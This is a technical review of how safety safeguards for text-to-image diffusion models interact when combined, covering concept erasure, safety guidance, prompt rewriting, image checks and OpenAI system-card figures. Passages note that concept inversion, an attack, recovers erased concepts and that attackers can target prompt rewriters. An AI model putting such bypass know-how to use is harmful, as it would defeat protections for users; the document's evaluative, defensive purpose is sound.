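⟨h, v⟩ is the size of the harmful part. Subtracting that part once would remove it, and subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so a value of 0.5 becomes −0.5.

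The table shows how much each version reduced the number of unsafe images, as judged by a vision-language model. The expected values are calculated from the results of each safeguard alone, assuming the safeguards fail independently. FID here measures how much the images for harmless captions differ from the unprotected model's.

| Safeguards | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | CLIP score | FID |
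|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding edit only | 80.0% | 55.6% | 27.0% | 30.86 | 19.30 |
| Suppression only | 74.0% | 90.0% | 68.8% | 31.03 | 12.66 |
| Both | 94.7% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 30.66 | 20.54 |
| Expected for both | 94.8% | 95.6% | 77.2% | | |

The combination matched the expected value on I2P and exceeded it on the two adversarial sets. The safeguards must therefore fail on largely different prompts, or the edit makes the later suppression more effective. Combining PromptSan's two methods, in either order, did no better than using the suffix alone. One likely reason is that both methods change the generator's input to satisfy a text classifier, while DTVI's safeguards act on different parts of the system and use different signals.

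The edit causes most of the effect on harmless images. Adding it to the suppression raised FID from 12.66 to 20.54, while adding the suppression to the edit raised it by only 1.24. If harmless images matter more than a few extra points of protection, suppression alone may be the better choice, at least for prompts like those in MMA-Diffusion.

The limit on the edit strongly affects this trade-off. Strengthening the edit from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the reduction in unsafe images only from 86.61% to 86.73%. This is more likely because most edits had reached the 10% limit than because, as Tan and colleagues suggest, the edit had already suppressed the main harmful meaning. When they raised the limit itself, the reduction kept growing, up to 92.92%, and FID rose to 27.68.

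Tan and colleagues did not test another order. Cross-attention needs an embedding from the first step, so the edit could not wait until after the suppression, but a system could start with suppression and the original embedding, then switch to the edited embedding after several steps. This would show whether suppression alone can protect the early steps and how much a later edit improves harmless images. The test would also need a version with new directions v, measured on edited prompts. The published directions come from unedited prompts, so they may not match the features the suppression receives.

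## Steering a model whose weights have already been changed

Guidance designed for the original network can also become less accurate after concept erasure. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* by adding Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or SAFREE to models that had already undergone erasure. Both safeguards start from a written list of unwanted concepts, and an erased model may no longer respond to the words on that list.

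Developers can't swap these two stages, but they can choose whether to design the guidance for the original network or for the erased one.

### Erasure from pairs of images

The erasure method in these tests is DUO, which Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. DUO trains the model on pairs of images instead of prompts. To make each pair, the researchers generated an unsafe image, added noise to it, and denoised it while steering away from a word such as "naked" and toward one such as "dressed". The two images therefore share a background and composition, and differ mainly in the unwanted content.

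Training makes the network better at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one. Let d⁺ be the change in the network's error on the safe image, compared with the original network, and d⁻ the change on the unsafe image. Apart from a penalty that protects the network's output for pure noise, the loss is

L = −log σ(−β · (d⁺ − d⁻))

where σ is the logistic function. The parameter β determines how far the network moves from the original. If d⁺ − d⁻ has reached −0.002, then β = 2000 gives σ(4) = 0.98 and little reason to continue, while β = 250 gives σ(0.5) = 0.62 and training goes on. A low β therefore means strong erasure.

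Park and colleagues left the cross-attention layers untrained so that the erasure would depend less on the prompt. They consider erasure compatible with other kinds of safeguards and recommend combining the two.

### The term that can shrink

Leaving out a momentum term that carries earlier corrections forward, Schramowski and colleagues define SLD's safety term as

γ = μ · [ε(z, c_S) − ε(z, ∅)]

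Here c_S is the embedding of the written list, so the bracket measures how much the list changes the network's noise prediction. If erasure has removed the network's response to those words, ε(z, c_S) moves closer to ε(z, ∅), so the bracket shrinks toward zero.

The factor μ, computed separately for each number in the latent, also depends on the list:

μ = min(1, s_S · |ε(z, c) − ε(z, c_S)|) if ε(z, c) − ε(z, c_S) < λ, and 0 otherwise

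The published equation has "max" instead of "min", but the text describes 1 as the upper limit. Shin and colleagues used the medium setting, which has s_S = 1000 and λ = 0.01 and starts the guidance after ten steps.

In a hypothetical example, the network predicts 0.20 for one number without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.34 with the list. Since 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04, μ = 1 and γ = 1 × (0.34 − 0.20) = 0.14. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.14) = −0.10, compared with 0.95 without SLD.

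Suppose erasure lowers the prediction for the list to 0.22, while an adversarial prompt still produces 0.30. The bracket shrinks to 0.02, so the guided prediction would be 0.80 if μ stayed at 1. But the prompt's prediction exceeds the list's by 0.08, which is above λ, so μ is 0. The guided prediction returns to 0.95, the same as without SLD.

### Results with the written list

Shin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce DUO models at four values of β and ran each with 50 denoising steps. For nudity, they used 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and counted an image as safe if NudeNet found no nudity. For violence, they used 150 I2P prompts with a very high predicted rate of inappropriate images and evaluated the results with the image classifier Q16.

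They also measured the images' similarity to those from the unprotected model as 1 minus LPIPS, which measures visual difference using an image-recognition network's features. Each cell below gives the share of safe images, then the similarity.

| Content | β | DUO alone | DUO and SLD | DUO and SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2000 | 18.7% / 0.92 | 58.0% / 0.83 | 57.3% / 0.75 |
| Violence | 1000 | 61.3% / 0.82 | 76.0% / 0.78 | 79.3% / 0.73 |
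| Violence | 500 | 75.3% / 0.63 | 77.3% / 0.64 | 78.7% / 0.60 |
| Violence | 250 | 60.7% / 0.32 | 56.0% / 0.31 | 54.0% / 0.31 |
| Nudity | 2000 | 44.2% / 0.80 | 48.4% / 0.78 | 56.8% / 0.68 |
| Nudity | 1000 | 71.6% / 0.77 | 71.6% / 0.74 | 68.4% / 0.67 |
| Nudity | 500 | 92.6% / 0.70 | 93.7% / 0.68 | 84.2% / 0.65 |
| Nudity | 250 | 89.7% / 0.54 | 94.7% / 0.54 | 93.7% / 0.55 |

The share of safe images rose in 11 of the 16 combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one, so the title's "ineffective" is too broad. On the most weakly erased model for violence, each safeguard alone roughly tripled the share of safe images, a gain far too large to be due to chance.

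The losses are less certain. With SAFREE on the β = 500 nudity model, unsafe images rose from 7 to 15 out of 95, an increase of about 1.8 standard deviations if the two results are independent. This setting matters in practice because Park and colleagues recommend it against attackers who lack access to the weights. At β = 250 on violence, unsafe images rose from 59 out of 150 to 66 with SLD and 69 with SAFREE, but differences of that size could easily be chance.

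The β = 250 violence model is also a poor test of guidance. It did worse than the β = 500 model despite stronger erasure, and its similarity of 0.32 suggests badly damaged images. When Park and colleagues erased violence, FID had already risen from 13.37 at β = 1000 to 18.28 at β = 500. Schramowski and colleagues noted that Q16 tends to flag harmless images, so it may have misjudged some of the damaged ones.

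Shin and colleagues base their conclusion on the balance between safety and similarity, which strengthens their case on nudity. The β = 2000 nudity model with SAFREE gave 57% safe images at a similarity of 0.68, while DUO alone at β = 500 gave 93% at 0.70, so stronger erasure worked much better than adding SAFREE. For violence, adding guidance worked better. The β = 1000 model with SLD was as safe as DUO alone at β = 500, and its similarity was 0.78 instead of 0.63.

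### Does the explanation fit?

Shin and colleagues say the results are poor because erased models have learned to ignore the words on the list. They neither measured the safety term nor ran SLD or SAFREE on the original model for comparison. Their violence results still allow a rough check, because a shrinking safety term should remove a smaller share of the remaining unsafe images as erasure gets stronger.

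| β | Unsafe images removed by SLD | Unsafe images removed by SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 48% | 48% |
| 1000 | 38% | 47% |
| 500 | 8% | 14% |
| 250 | −12% | −17% |

On the original model, Schramowski and colleagues' medium setting lowered the rate of inappropriate images for violence from 43% to 23%, a relative reduction of 47%. SLD worked about as well after weak erasure as with no erasure, but lost its effect as erasure got stronger. The close match at β = 2000 is partly luck, because the two experiments used different prompts and lists, but the decline fits the explanation.

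The nudity results don't show this pattern. SLD removed 8% of the remaining unsafe images at β = 2000, none at β = 1000 and about half at β = 250, although that was a drop from only ten images to five. The lists make the difference between the two kinds of content harder to explain. Park and colleagues erased violence as four concepts (blood, suffering, gun and horror), and the list for violence contained nearly the same four concepts. If erasing the listed words were the main problem, guidance against violence should have weakened the most.

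SAFREE's edit may also turn a prompt on which DUO's erasure works into one on which it doesn't, much as PromptSan's edit may give the suffix an embedding unlike those it was trained on. SAFREE computes its projections from the text encoder's vectors, and DUO changes neither the encoder nor the cross-attention layers that bring those vectors into the network. SAFREE's list therefore defines the same unwanted subspace before and after erasure, and the network receives the same edited embedding, but the erased network may generate a different image from it.

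An erased network may still respond to SLD's list of unsafe concepts, but differently from the original network. It might respond to "nudity" by predicting a clothed figure, in which case the safety term would keep its size but point in the wrong direction. A direct test would compute the safety term with a copy of the original network and use the erased network for everything else. If SLD then recovered its full effect, that would show it had weakened because the erased network lost its original response to the list.

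Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all inappropriate images from training data, since SLD can steer a model away from a concept only if the model has learned something about it. Yet SLD also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. At its strongest setting, SLD lowered the rate for sexual prompts from 29% to 5%, compared with 35% to 6% on version 1.4. Without SLD, the filtered model still produced many sexual images, so it had evidently learned enough about the concept for SLD to work.

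### Replacing the list with a learned embedding

The repair that Shin and colleagues propose uses a technique called concept inversion, which other researchers developed to attack erased models. It searches for an embedding that makes the erased network draw the unwanted concept again. The network's weights θ stay fixed while the search adjusts a vector c to minimise its error in predicting the noise ε added to harmful images:

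c* = argmin E‖ε − ε_θ(z, c)‖²

The search took 3,000 steps, or about 15 minutes per model on one consumer graphics card. It used 77 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, and 150 images from prompts outside the test set for violence.

An attacker would put c* in the prompt, but Shin and colleagues substitute it for the written list, so the system only steers away from it. In SLD, ε(z, c*) should differ clearly from ε(z, ∅), which restores the bracketed difference in the safety term. In SAFREE, c* defines the unwanted subspace. The cells below again give safe images and similarity.

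| Content | β | DUO and SLD, learned embedding | DUO and SAFREE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2000 | 76.0% / 0.79 | 83.3% / 0.71 |
| Violence | 1000 | 88.0% / 0.69 | 94.7% / 0.68 |
| Violence | 500 | 81.3% / 0.42 | 93.3% / 0.41 |
| Violence | 250 | 62.0% / 0.22 | 74.0% / 0.18 |
| Nudity | 2000 | 93.7% / 0.71 | 94.7% / 0.63 |
| Nudity | 1000 | 98.9% / 0.63 | 95.8% / 0.59 |
| Nudity | 500 | 97.9% / 0.56 | 96.8% / 0.56 |
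| Nudity | 250 | 100% / 0.42 | 98.9% / 0.49 |

The learned embedding produced more safe images than the list in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was for SLD on the β = 2000 nudity model, from 48% to 94%. The embedding also lowered similarity in every combination, by 0.03 to 0.22. Shin and colleagues don't specify which prompts they used to measure similarity. If they used the harmful ones, part of the drop is unavoidable, because a safe image has to differ from the unsafe original.

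The repair has a clear advantage for violence, where DUO alone never got above 75% safe images. For nudity, the gain over choosing a stronger erasure can be small. The β = 2000 model with SLD and the learned embedding reached 94% safe images at a similarity of 0.71, while DUO alone at β = 500 reached 93% at 0.70.

These gains don't prove that the list had lost its meaning, because a vector fitted to actual harmful images might also work better than a list of words on the original model. Shin and colleagues did not test that, but their transfer experiment makes it more plausible. They used the nudity embedding found for the β = 500 model on the other three, where SLD produced 91% to 100% safe images and SAFREE 97% to 99%. The same embedding also made the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate harmful images. It therefore seems to capture the concept in a form that the original and erased models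 share.

Transfer would let a developer keep one embedding through several rounds of erasure. The developer would have to keep it private, because anyone able to enter it as a prompt could use it to undo the erasure. Erasure should interfere less with the STG method of Na and colleagues, which steers using the image as it forms and needs no list.

The value of β does not reliably indicate how much of a concept remains in a different model. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), DUO reduced recognition of Angelina Jolie in a few-step generator from 80% to 28% at β = 250, but only to 70% at β = 500 and 78% at β = 1000. A developer adding guidance to an erased model would therefore need to measure how much of the concept remains.

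### Several erasures in a row

Order also matters among erasures when requests arrive over time, because each new erasure starts from weights that the previous ones changed. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) compares sequential erasure, which removes each new concept from the latest model, with simultaneous erasure, which returns to the original weights and removes all the concepts requested so far together.

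The experiments used a version of Stable Diffusion that can draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, with classifiers to recognise them. One experiment erased 12 styles and another erased 12 objects. With concept ablation, the erased concepts stayed erased whether they were removed one after another or all at once. But sequential erasure quickly damaged everything else, and after 12 requests the model could no longer produce meaningful images. Simultaneous erasure preserved other concepts much better.

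Lee and colleagues trace the damage to weight drift, the distance ‖θₙ − θ₀‖ between the weights after n erasures and the original weights. Drift was similar for the two approaches after one request. With more requests, it grew rapidly under sequential erasure but stayed nearly constant under simultaneous erasure. Drift was also small when each concept was erased from a fresh copy of the original model, so the individual concepts did not require large changes.

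They also derive an approximate limit on the harm that drift can do. If L is the loss on the concepts to be kept and d is the drift, then

|L(θₙ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ‖∇L(θ₀)‖ · d + ½ · ‖H‖ · d²

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H its matrix of second derivatives. Doubling the drift doubles the first term and quadruples the second. This is only an upper limit, so a large drift allows damage without making it certain. Better evidence comes from the add-on methods that the team tested, which reduced drift and preserved more of the other concepts.

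The amount of training does not explain the difference. In a control experiment, the team stopped each run once it had erased 99% of the target images. Both approaches had used 2,100 steps by the sixth concept, yet sequential erasure still drifted much further. Simultaneous erasure takes more steps overall because it starts again at each request. Its runs for one to six concepts total 5,600 steps, compared with 2,100 for sequential erasure.

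With model merging, one of the add-on methods, the order of erasures largely stops mattering. It erases each concept separately from the original weights, keeps the largest changes from each run and averages them, so no erasure starts from the result of another. Among the general methods for limiting drift, it preserved other concepts best. Park and colleagues similarly trained DUO on four violence concepts separately, then merged the results. But averaging can weaken an erasure. When Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original to the erased weights, the concept remained fully visible up to a threshold and then vanished abruptly, so a weakened erasure may fail completely.

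### Interference between edits

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, extended the sequence to 100 concepts and analysed how the damage accumulates. They studied methods that compute each change to the cross-attention weights directly. For a single-token concept, such an edit adds a matrix αβᵀ, which changes the layer's output for a prompt vector c by α(β · c). After N edits, the squared size of the total change is

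Σᵢ (βᵢ · c)² ‖αᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (βᵢ · c)(βⱼ · c)(αᵢ · αⱼ)

With 100 edits, the first sum has 100 terms for the edits' separate effects, and the second has 9,900 terms for their interactions. If each edit moves the output for an unrelated prompt by 0.01, the total change is 1.00 when all the movements point the same way, but only 0.10 when they are perpendicular to one another.

Edits for celebrities tend to overlap because they all redirect a name to the same replacement, "person". The CEASE method keeps the output for "person" fixed. When it detects interference, it also removes the main directions of past edits from the new edit. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 100 celebrity erasures. FID compares the edited model's images for everyday captions with the unedited model's.

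| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 |
| Concept ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7 |
| Lee and colleagues' gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 303.9 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

CEASE builds on SPEED, an earlier direct editing method, and erases slightly less but preserves much more of what the model should keep. Gradient projection, which keeps an erasure from disturbing similar concepts, was among the best methods in Lee and colleagues' sequences of up to 12 erasures, but it failed completely in this longer sequence.

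Earlier erasures can also weaken. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, deleted individual training images instead of concepts. The model's reconstruction of the first deleted image initially became less similar to the original, but the similarity sometimes rose again with later deletions. This does not always happen. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) shows example images from a sequence of erasures in which no erased style returned.

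### Changing the sequence of concepts

Lee and colleagues drew one random sequence of 12 concepts for each of their two main experiments and did not test the same concepts in a different order. They found that erasing concepts one after another is worse than erasing them together, but they tested only one order, so their comparison does not show whether one sequence is better than another.

Wu and colleagues ran CEASE on the same 100 celebrities in five random orders, and the results hardly changed. FID on everyday captions was 46.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the CLIP score was 26.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05. However, they tested only CEASE, which is designed to suppress interference, and order may matter less for celebrities, who are similar to one another, than for a mixture of people, styles and violence. The results are also averages over all 100 names, which could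 hide weaker erasure near the end of the sequence, because CEASE restricts later edits more than earlier ones.

Jeong and colleagues found larger effects when they varied the order of image deletions on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of two existing methods, SISS succeeded on an average of 74.67% of the images, with a standard deviation of 14.64 points, and ReTrack on 85.33%, with a standard deviation of 9.31 points. The researchers' own method, designed to keep later updates from reversing earlier deletions, averaged 90.67%, with a standard deviation of 2.79 points.

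## Rewriting the prompt and checking the finished image

A safeguard can also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, so that the text encoder receives only the new version. Some systems do this to remove harmful content, while others, such as Z-Image with its prompt enhancer, do it to add detail. Either way, a text classifier that runs before the rewrite does not check the text that the generator receives.

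### Checking one text and using another

Programmers call a similar fault "time-of-check to time-of-use". A program checks that a user may open a file, then opens it a moment later. If someone swaps the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. The analogy with image generation is imperfect, because in software an attacker often makes the swap, whereas here the system itself rewrites the prompt and may well make it safer. The remedy in both cases is to check the version that the system will use.

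Suppose a language model rewrites three prompts, and a text classifier detects only explicit wording. The first prompt is harmful, and the rewrite makes it safe. The second is harmless, but the rewrite adds an explicit detail. The third is harmful, and the rewrite replaces the explicit words with milder ones that still produce an unsafe image.

| Prompt | Check before the rewrite | Check after the rewrite | Check at both points |
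|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, made safe | blocked | safe image | blocked |
| Harmless, explicit detail added | unsafe image | blocked | blocked |
| Harmful, wording softened | blocked | unsafe image | blocked |

Checking at both points stops both unsafe images, but it also refuses the first user a picture that would have been safe. A system can avoid that refusal by sending prompts flagged by the first check to the rewriter instead of blocking them. The third prompt then reaches the generator, and only a check on the finished image can catch it.

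Even when the classifier runs after the rewrite, it can check different text from what the generator uses, because the 77-token limit in Stable Diffusion 1.4 cuts off the end of a long rewrite. If the words meant to make the image safe come last, the classifier checks words that never reach the generator.

### VALOR: two text checks and an image check

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describe a system called VALOR that checks the text both before and after the rewrite. It works as follows:

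1. Three detectors examine the user's prompt. One looks for banned words, and another measures the prompt's similarity to a list of unsafe phrases. The third looks for combinations that break social norms, such as a sensitive place and an act that would be improper there.
2. A grammatical parser looks for prohibitions. A prompt for a sign that forbids nudity may produce nudity, because image generators handle negation poorly.
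3. If the prompt is risky, a chat model rewrites it under instructions that depend on the kind of risk.
4. The system checks the rewritten text and uses it only if it passes.
5. The generator draws the image, and an image checker examines it.
6. If the image is unsafe, the system adds a phrase to the rewritten prompt that asks for an illustration with respectful composition, and generates again.

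The paper doesn't specify what happens when a rewrite fails the check in step 4, or describe a check on the image from step 6. The missing image check could matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 requests produce 100 unsafe images and the checker catches 90 of them. If the system refused those 90 requests, users would see 10 unsafe images. If it generated new images instead and the added phrase didn't help, about nine of the 90 would be unsafe, for a total of 19. Checking the new images would reduce the total to about 11. The added phrase should make the new images safer than this, but the example shows why a check should follow the last change.

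The team tested VALOR with four chat models and four image generators. These are the shares of safe images for sexual prompts from I2P:

| Image generator | No safeguards | DeepSeek, 7B | Qwen1.5, 1.8B | Zephyr, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.9% | 92.7% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 78.7% | 99.3% | 90.7% | 98.7% | 92.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 72.2% | 98.0% | 88.7% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
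| PixArt-α | 93.7% | 100% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

The choice of chat model had a large effect. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the smallest chat model left 11.3% of the images unsafe and DeepSeek left 2.0%. The checks around a rewriter evidently don't make up for a weak rewriter.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR's 92.7% is about the same as SAFREE's 92.2% and slightly below the 92.9% for RECE, a concept erasure method, although the paper describes VALOR as the best. VALOR has a clearer advantage in CLIP score on these prompts, at 27.69, compared with 21.66 for SAFREE, 21.05 for RECE and 26.70 for the unprotected model. But if the score compares each image with the rewritten prompt, it measures only how well the image matches the new text, not the user's original request. On everyday captions, VALOR's CLIP score equalled the unprotected model's, which is expected if the system left nearly all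 of them unchanged.

VALOR removed at least 98% of the nudity when tested on prompts from four published attack methods. Rewriting the prompt probably helps because these attacks often depend on exact strings of tokens, which a rewrite replaces with ordinary language. An attacker who knows about the rewriter can try to influence it instead, so results on existing attacks may overstate the protection.

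### What the VALOR ablations can show

Zhao and colleagues removed the detectors one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used DeepSeek, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 412 prompts about conduct in sensitive places. They had labelled about 63% of the prompts as harmful.

| Version | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 0% | 91.5% |
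| Every prompt rewritten | 0% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Without banned words | 13.5% | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| Without phrase similarity | 16.6% | 4.6% | 97.1% |
| Without social norms | 12.7% | 8.5% | 96.1% |
| Full VALOR | 11.2% | 6.5% | 96.8% |

The percentages correspond to 35 unsafe images without safeguards, 13 with full VALOR and 11 to 16 with the other versions. The differences between versions are too small to show that any one detector makes the images safer. Rewriting every prompt was at least as safe as rewriting only the flagged ones, so the gate's main benefit is that it leaves most harmless prompts unchanged.

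Full VALOR flagged about 240 prompts but reduced the number of unsafe images by only 22. Most prompts labelled harmful therefore produced images that counted as safe even without safeguards. Either the generator seldom drew the improper act, or the safety measure detects nudity and violence but not breaches of social norms.

The team didn't test removing the check on the rewritten text or the check on the image, so we can't tell how much either one adds. Those ablations would have been the most useful for a question about order. In the ablation, 91.5% of the generator's images are safe without safeguards, but the main results put the figure at 84.9% for the same generator and kind of prompt. The percentages in the main results are consistent with a total of 152 prompts, 91 harmful and 61 harmless, so they may come from a subset.

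### Editing the image after generation

A prompt rewriter has to predict what the generator will draw. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by correcting the image after generation. Its model can read and produce both text and images. It receives the prompt and the finished image, writes an assessment, and either accepts the image or draws a safer version, which it then assesses too. It doesn't need access to the generator's internals, so it can work with any text-to-image model.

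The training data still came from rewritten prompts. For each of 27,253 prompts, the team generated an image with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and had GPT-4o judge it against written policies. If the image broke a policy, GPT-4o described a small correction and rewrote the prompt, and Stable Diffusion generated a new image, for up to four rounds. Unlike VALOR's chat model, GPT-4o received the image as input when it rewrote the prompt.

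Zhang and colleagues compared SafeEditor with PromptGuard and SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P and 200 sexual prompts from another set. They class PromptGuard and SAFREE as prompt modification, although both methods work on vectors instead of words. They used GPT-4o to rate safety and to give each image an intent score from 1 to 3 for how well it expressed the user's underlying intent in a harmless way.

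| Safeguard | Safe images | Intent score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.26% | 1.790 | 33.57 |
| PromptGuard | 96.92% | 1.688 | 25.06 |
| SAFREE | 93.84% | 1.862 | 32.34 |
| SafeEditor | 94.35% | 1.878 | 32.55 |

PromptGuard was the safest but often produced images that no longer matched the prompt. SafeEditor and SAFREE, which acts before the image exists, both kept much closer to the prompt. On about 4,900 prompts, the difference in safety between those two is roughly 25 images, or about one standard deviation. The table therefore doesn't show that correcting the image works better than editing the embedding. GPT-4o did the scoring and also supplied the judgements used to train SafeEditor, which may give SafeEditor a small advantage.

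SafeEditor's advantage in the paper's figures is much larger for false alarms. On safe images generated from I2P prompts, its rate was 0.35%, compared with 16.93% and 37.67% for two image checkers, LLaVAGuard and ImageGuard. However, an image counts as a false alarm for SafeEditor only if the model still rejects it after three rounds of editing. The rate therefore excludes cases where SafeEditor needlessly redraws a safe picture and then accepts the result, although the user gets a different picture, which would count as benign disturbance.

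SafeEditor also relies on its own check of whether an image is safe enough, so an unsafe image that it fails to recognise passes unedited. A system that uses it would therefore benefit from a separate image checker at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that more rounds of editing made images safer on average, but that too many could make the model overcautious and lower the overall quality.

### The order in OpenAI's systems

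OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, covers an image generator inside a chat model. The chat model can refuse a request, and separate safeguards can block the prompt or the finished image. OpenAI tested the system on thousands of adversarial conversations. With only prompt and image blocking, 4.5% of the results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model lowered the share of unsafe results to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%.

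According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), safety classifiers first evaluate the request and can refuse it. A second model, the monitor, then checks all the text and images that go into the image generation tool, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. The card does not specify where any rewriting takes place. If a language model rewrites the request between the classifiers and the monitor, the classifiers would check the original and the monitor would check the rewritten version, since that is what the tool receives.

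The second text check matters most in thinking mode, where the system can search the web and expand a short prompt into a detailed picture. A check on the user's prompt cannot cover facts that the system finds later. In a few cases, an expert on biological weapons judged that test images, such as infographics, were accurate enough to help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI now applies a special policy on biological risks to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs.

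Thinking mode also turns harmful requests into safe ones, so its evaluation is the closest thing in the card to a test of rewriting. OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts and had a grader decide which violated its policies. It then measured how many of the violating images each layer of safeguards would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
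| Images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violating images caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Uncaught violating images, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, but the violating images that got past the safeguards made up almost the same share of all images. This is probably because it mainly transformed the obvious requests, which the later layers would have caught anyway, and left the difficult ones. Softened wording in the rewritten requests may also have made the prompt layer miss some violations, as in the third example above. With only 27 and 58 uncaught images, the test was too small to rule out a moderate improvement from thinking mode.

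Thinking mode may not have reduced the number of unsafe images that users see, but it did reduce how often the safeguards would have blocked a violating image, from 21.1% of all cases in standard mode to 5.8%. Many users presumably received an acceptable picture instead of a refusal.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the same order, with language models now making the first policy check. The system now also analyzes input images and prompts together, since an ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can be harmful in combination. The larger of the two new models gave a safe image for 77.0% of the adversarial prompts, was blocked for 21.9% and showed an unsafe image for 1.09%. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the difference is not statistically significant.

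The system relies on blocking more for some subjects than for others. For sexual prompts, it blocked 89.1% and gave a safe image for 10.4%, while for political prompts it blocked 9.2% and gave a safe image for 90.4%. The card combines prompt blocks and image blocks in one figure, so readers can no longer calculate what each layer contributes. It doesn't mention prompt rewriting. The 2025 addendum reported how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests, but neither 2026 card does.

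Checks on video cover more than checks on images. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2* card, safety models check the prompt, the output frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the output scenes.

An outside evaluation suggests that other companies differ in how much they rely on rewriting. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as modifying prompts to make the images safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets highly toxic content through. On one benchmark of harmful prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. The two image generators differ in many other ways, so the 12-point difference is weak evidence for rewriting.

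### The case for a last check on the image

An image checker examines the picture that results from all the earlier changes. It can catch visible harmful content whether a rewriter added a harmful detail, a suffix lowered a text classifier's score or an embedding edit failed. It can also catch unsafe images from prompts that contain nothing suspicious. Zhang and colleagues show a short prompt with no explicit words that led Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw a nude figure.

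OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 show how well a check on the finished image can complement a check on the prompt. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, 2.9% would get past both checks, and 3.9% did. In thinking mode, 12.5% got past both, compared with an expected 12.1%. The two checks therefore fail on largely different images, probably because one examines words and the other pixels. With the image check alone, 87 violating images in standard mode would have reached the user instead of 27.

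The main drawback of checking the finished image is that a refusal wastes the time spent generating it. On Zhao and colleagues' machine, Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 35.5 seconds per image, and VALOR with DeepSeek added only 2.2 seconds. A second attempt after a refusal takes another 35.5 seconds. InGuard's check during denoising saves about half of the generation time. A prompt check saves all of it for the requests it blocks, so even a system with a very good image checker has reason to check the text first.

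Image checkers also make mistakes. On OVERT, a dataset consisting mostly of prompts that look harmful but aren't, Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVAGuard wrongly rejected 10.5% of the safe images and ImageGuard 31.4%. GPT-4o was used to determine which images were safe, so some of these errors may only reflect differences between its policy and the checkers' policies. But even a low error rate affects many people in a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's systems. A checker that wrongly blocked 1% of these would reject 40 million images a week.

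The checker's miss rate also depends on which safeguards run before it. OpenAI's image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images in standard mode but 23.1% in thinking mode, where transforming harmful requests had already removed many of the easier cases. A developer who tests a checker on an unprotected generator may therefore overestimate the share of unsafe images it will catch when other safeguards run first.

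## How to measure the effect of an order

An experiment on order has to test the safeguards separately and together. For two safeguards, A and B, this takes at least five versions of the same system: no safeguards, A only, B only, A before B, and B before A.

### What the five versions show

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A only and no safeguards | How well A works by itself (and likewise for B) |
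| A before B and A only | What B adds once A has acted |
| B before A and B only | What A adds once B has acted |
| Either combination and the better single safeguard | Whether it is worth running both |
| A before B and B before A | The effect of the order |

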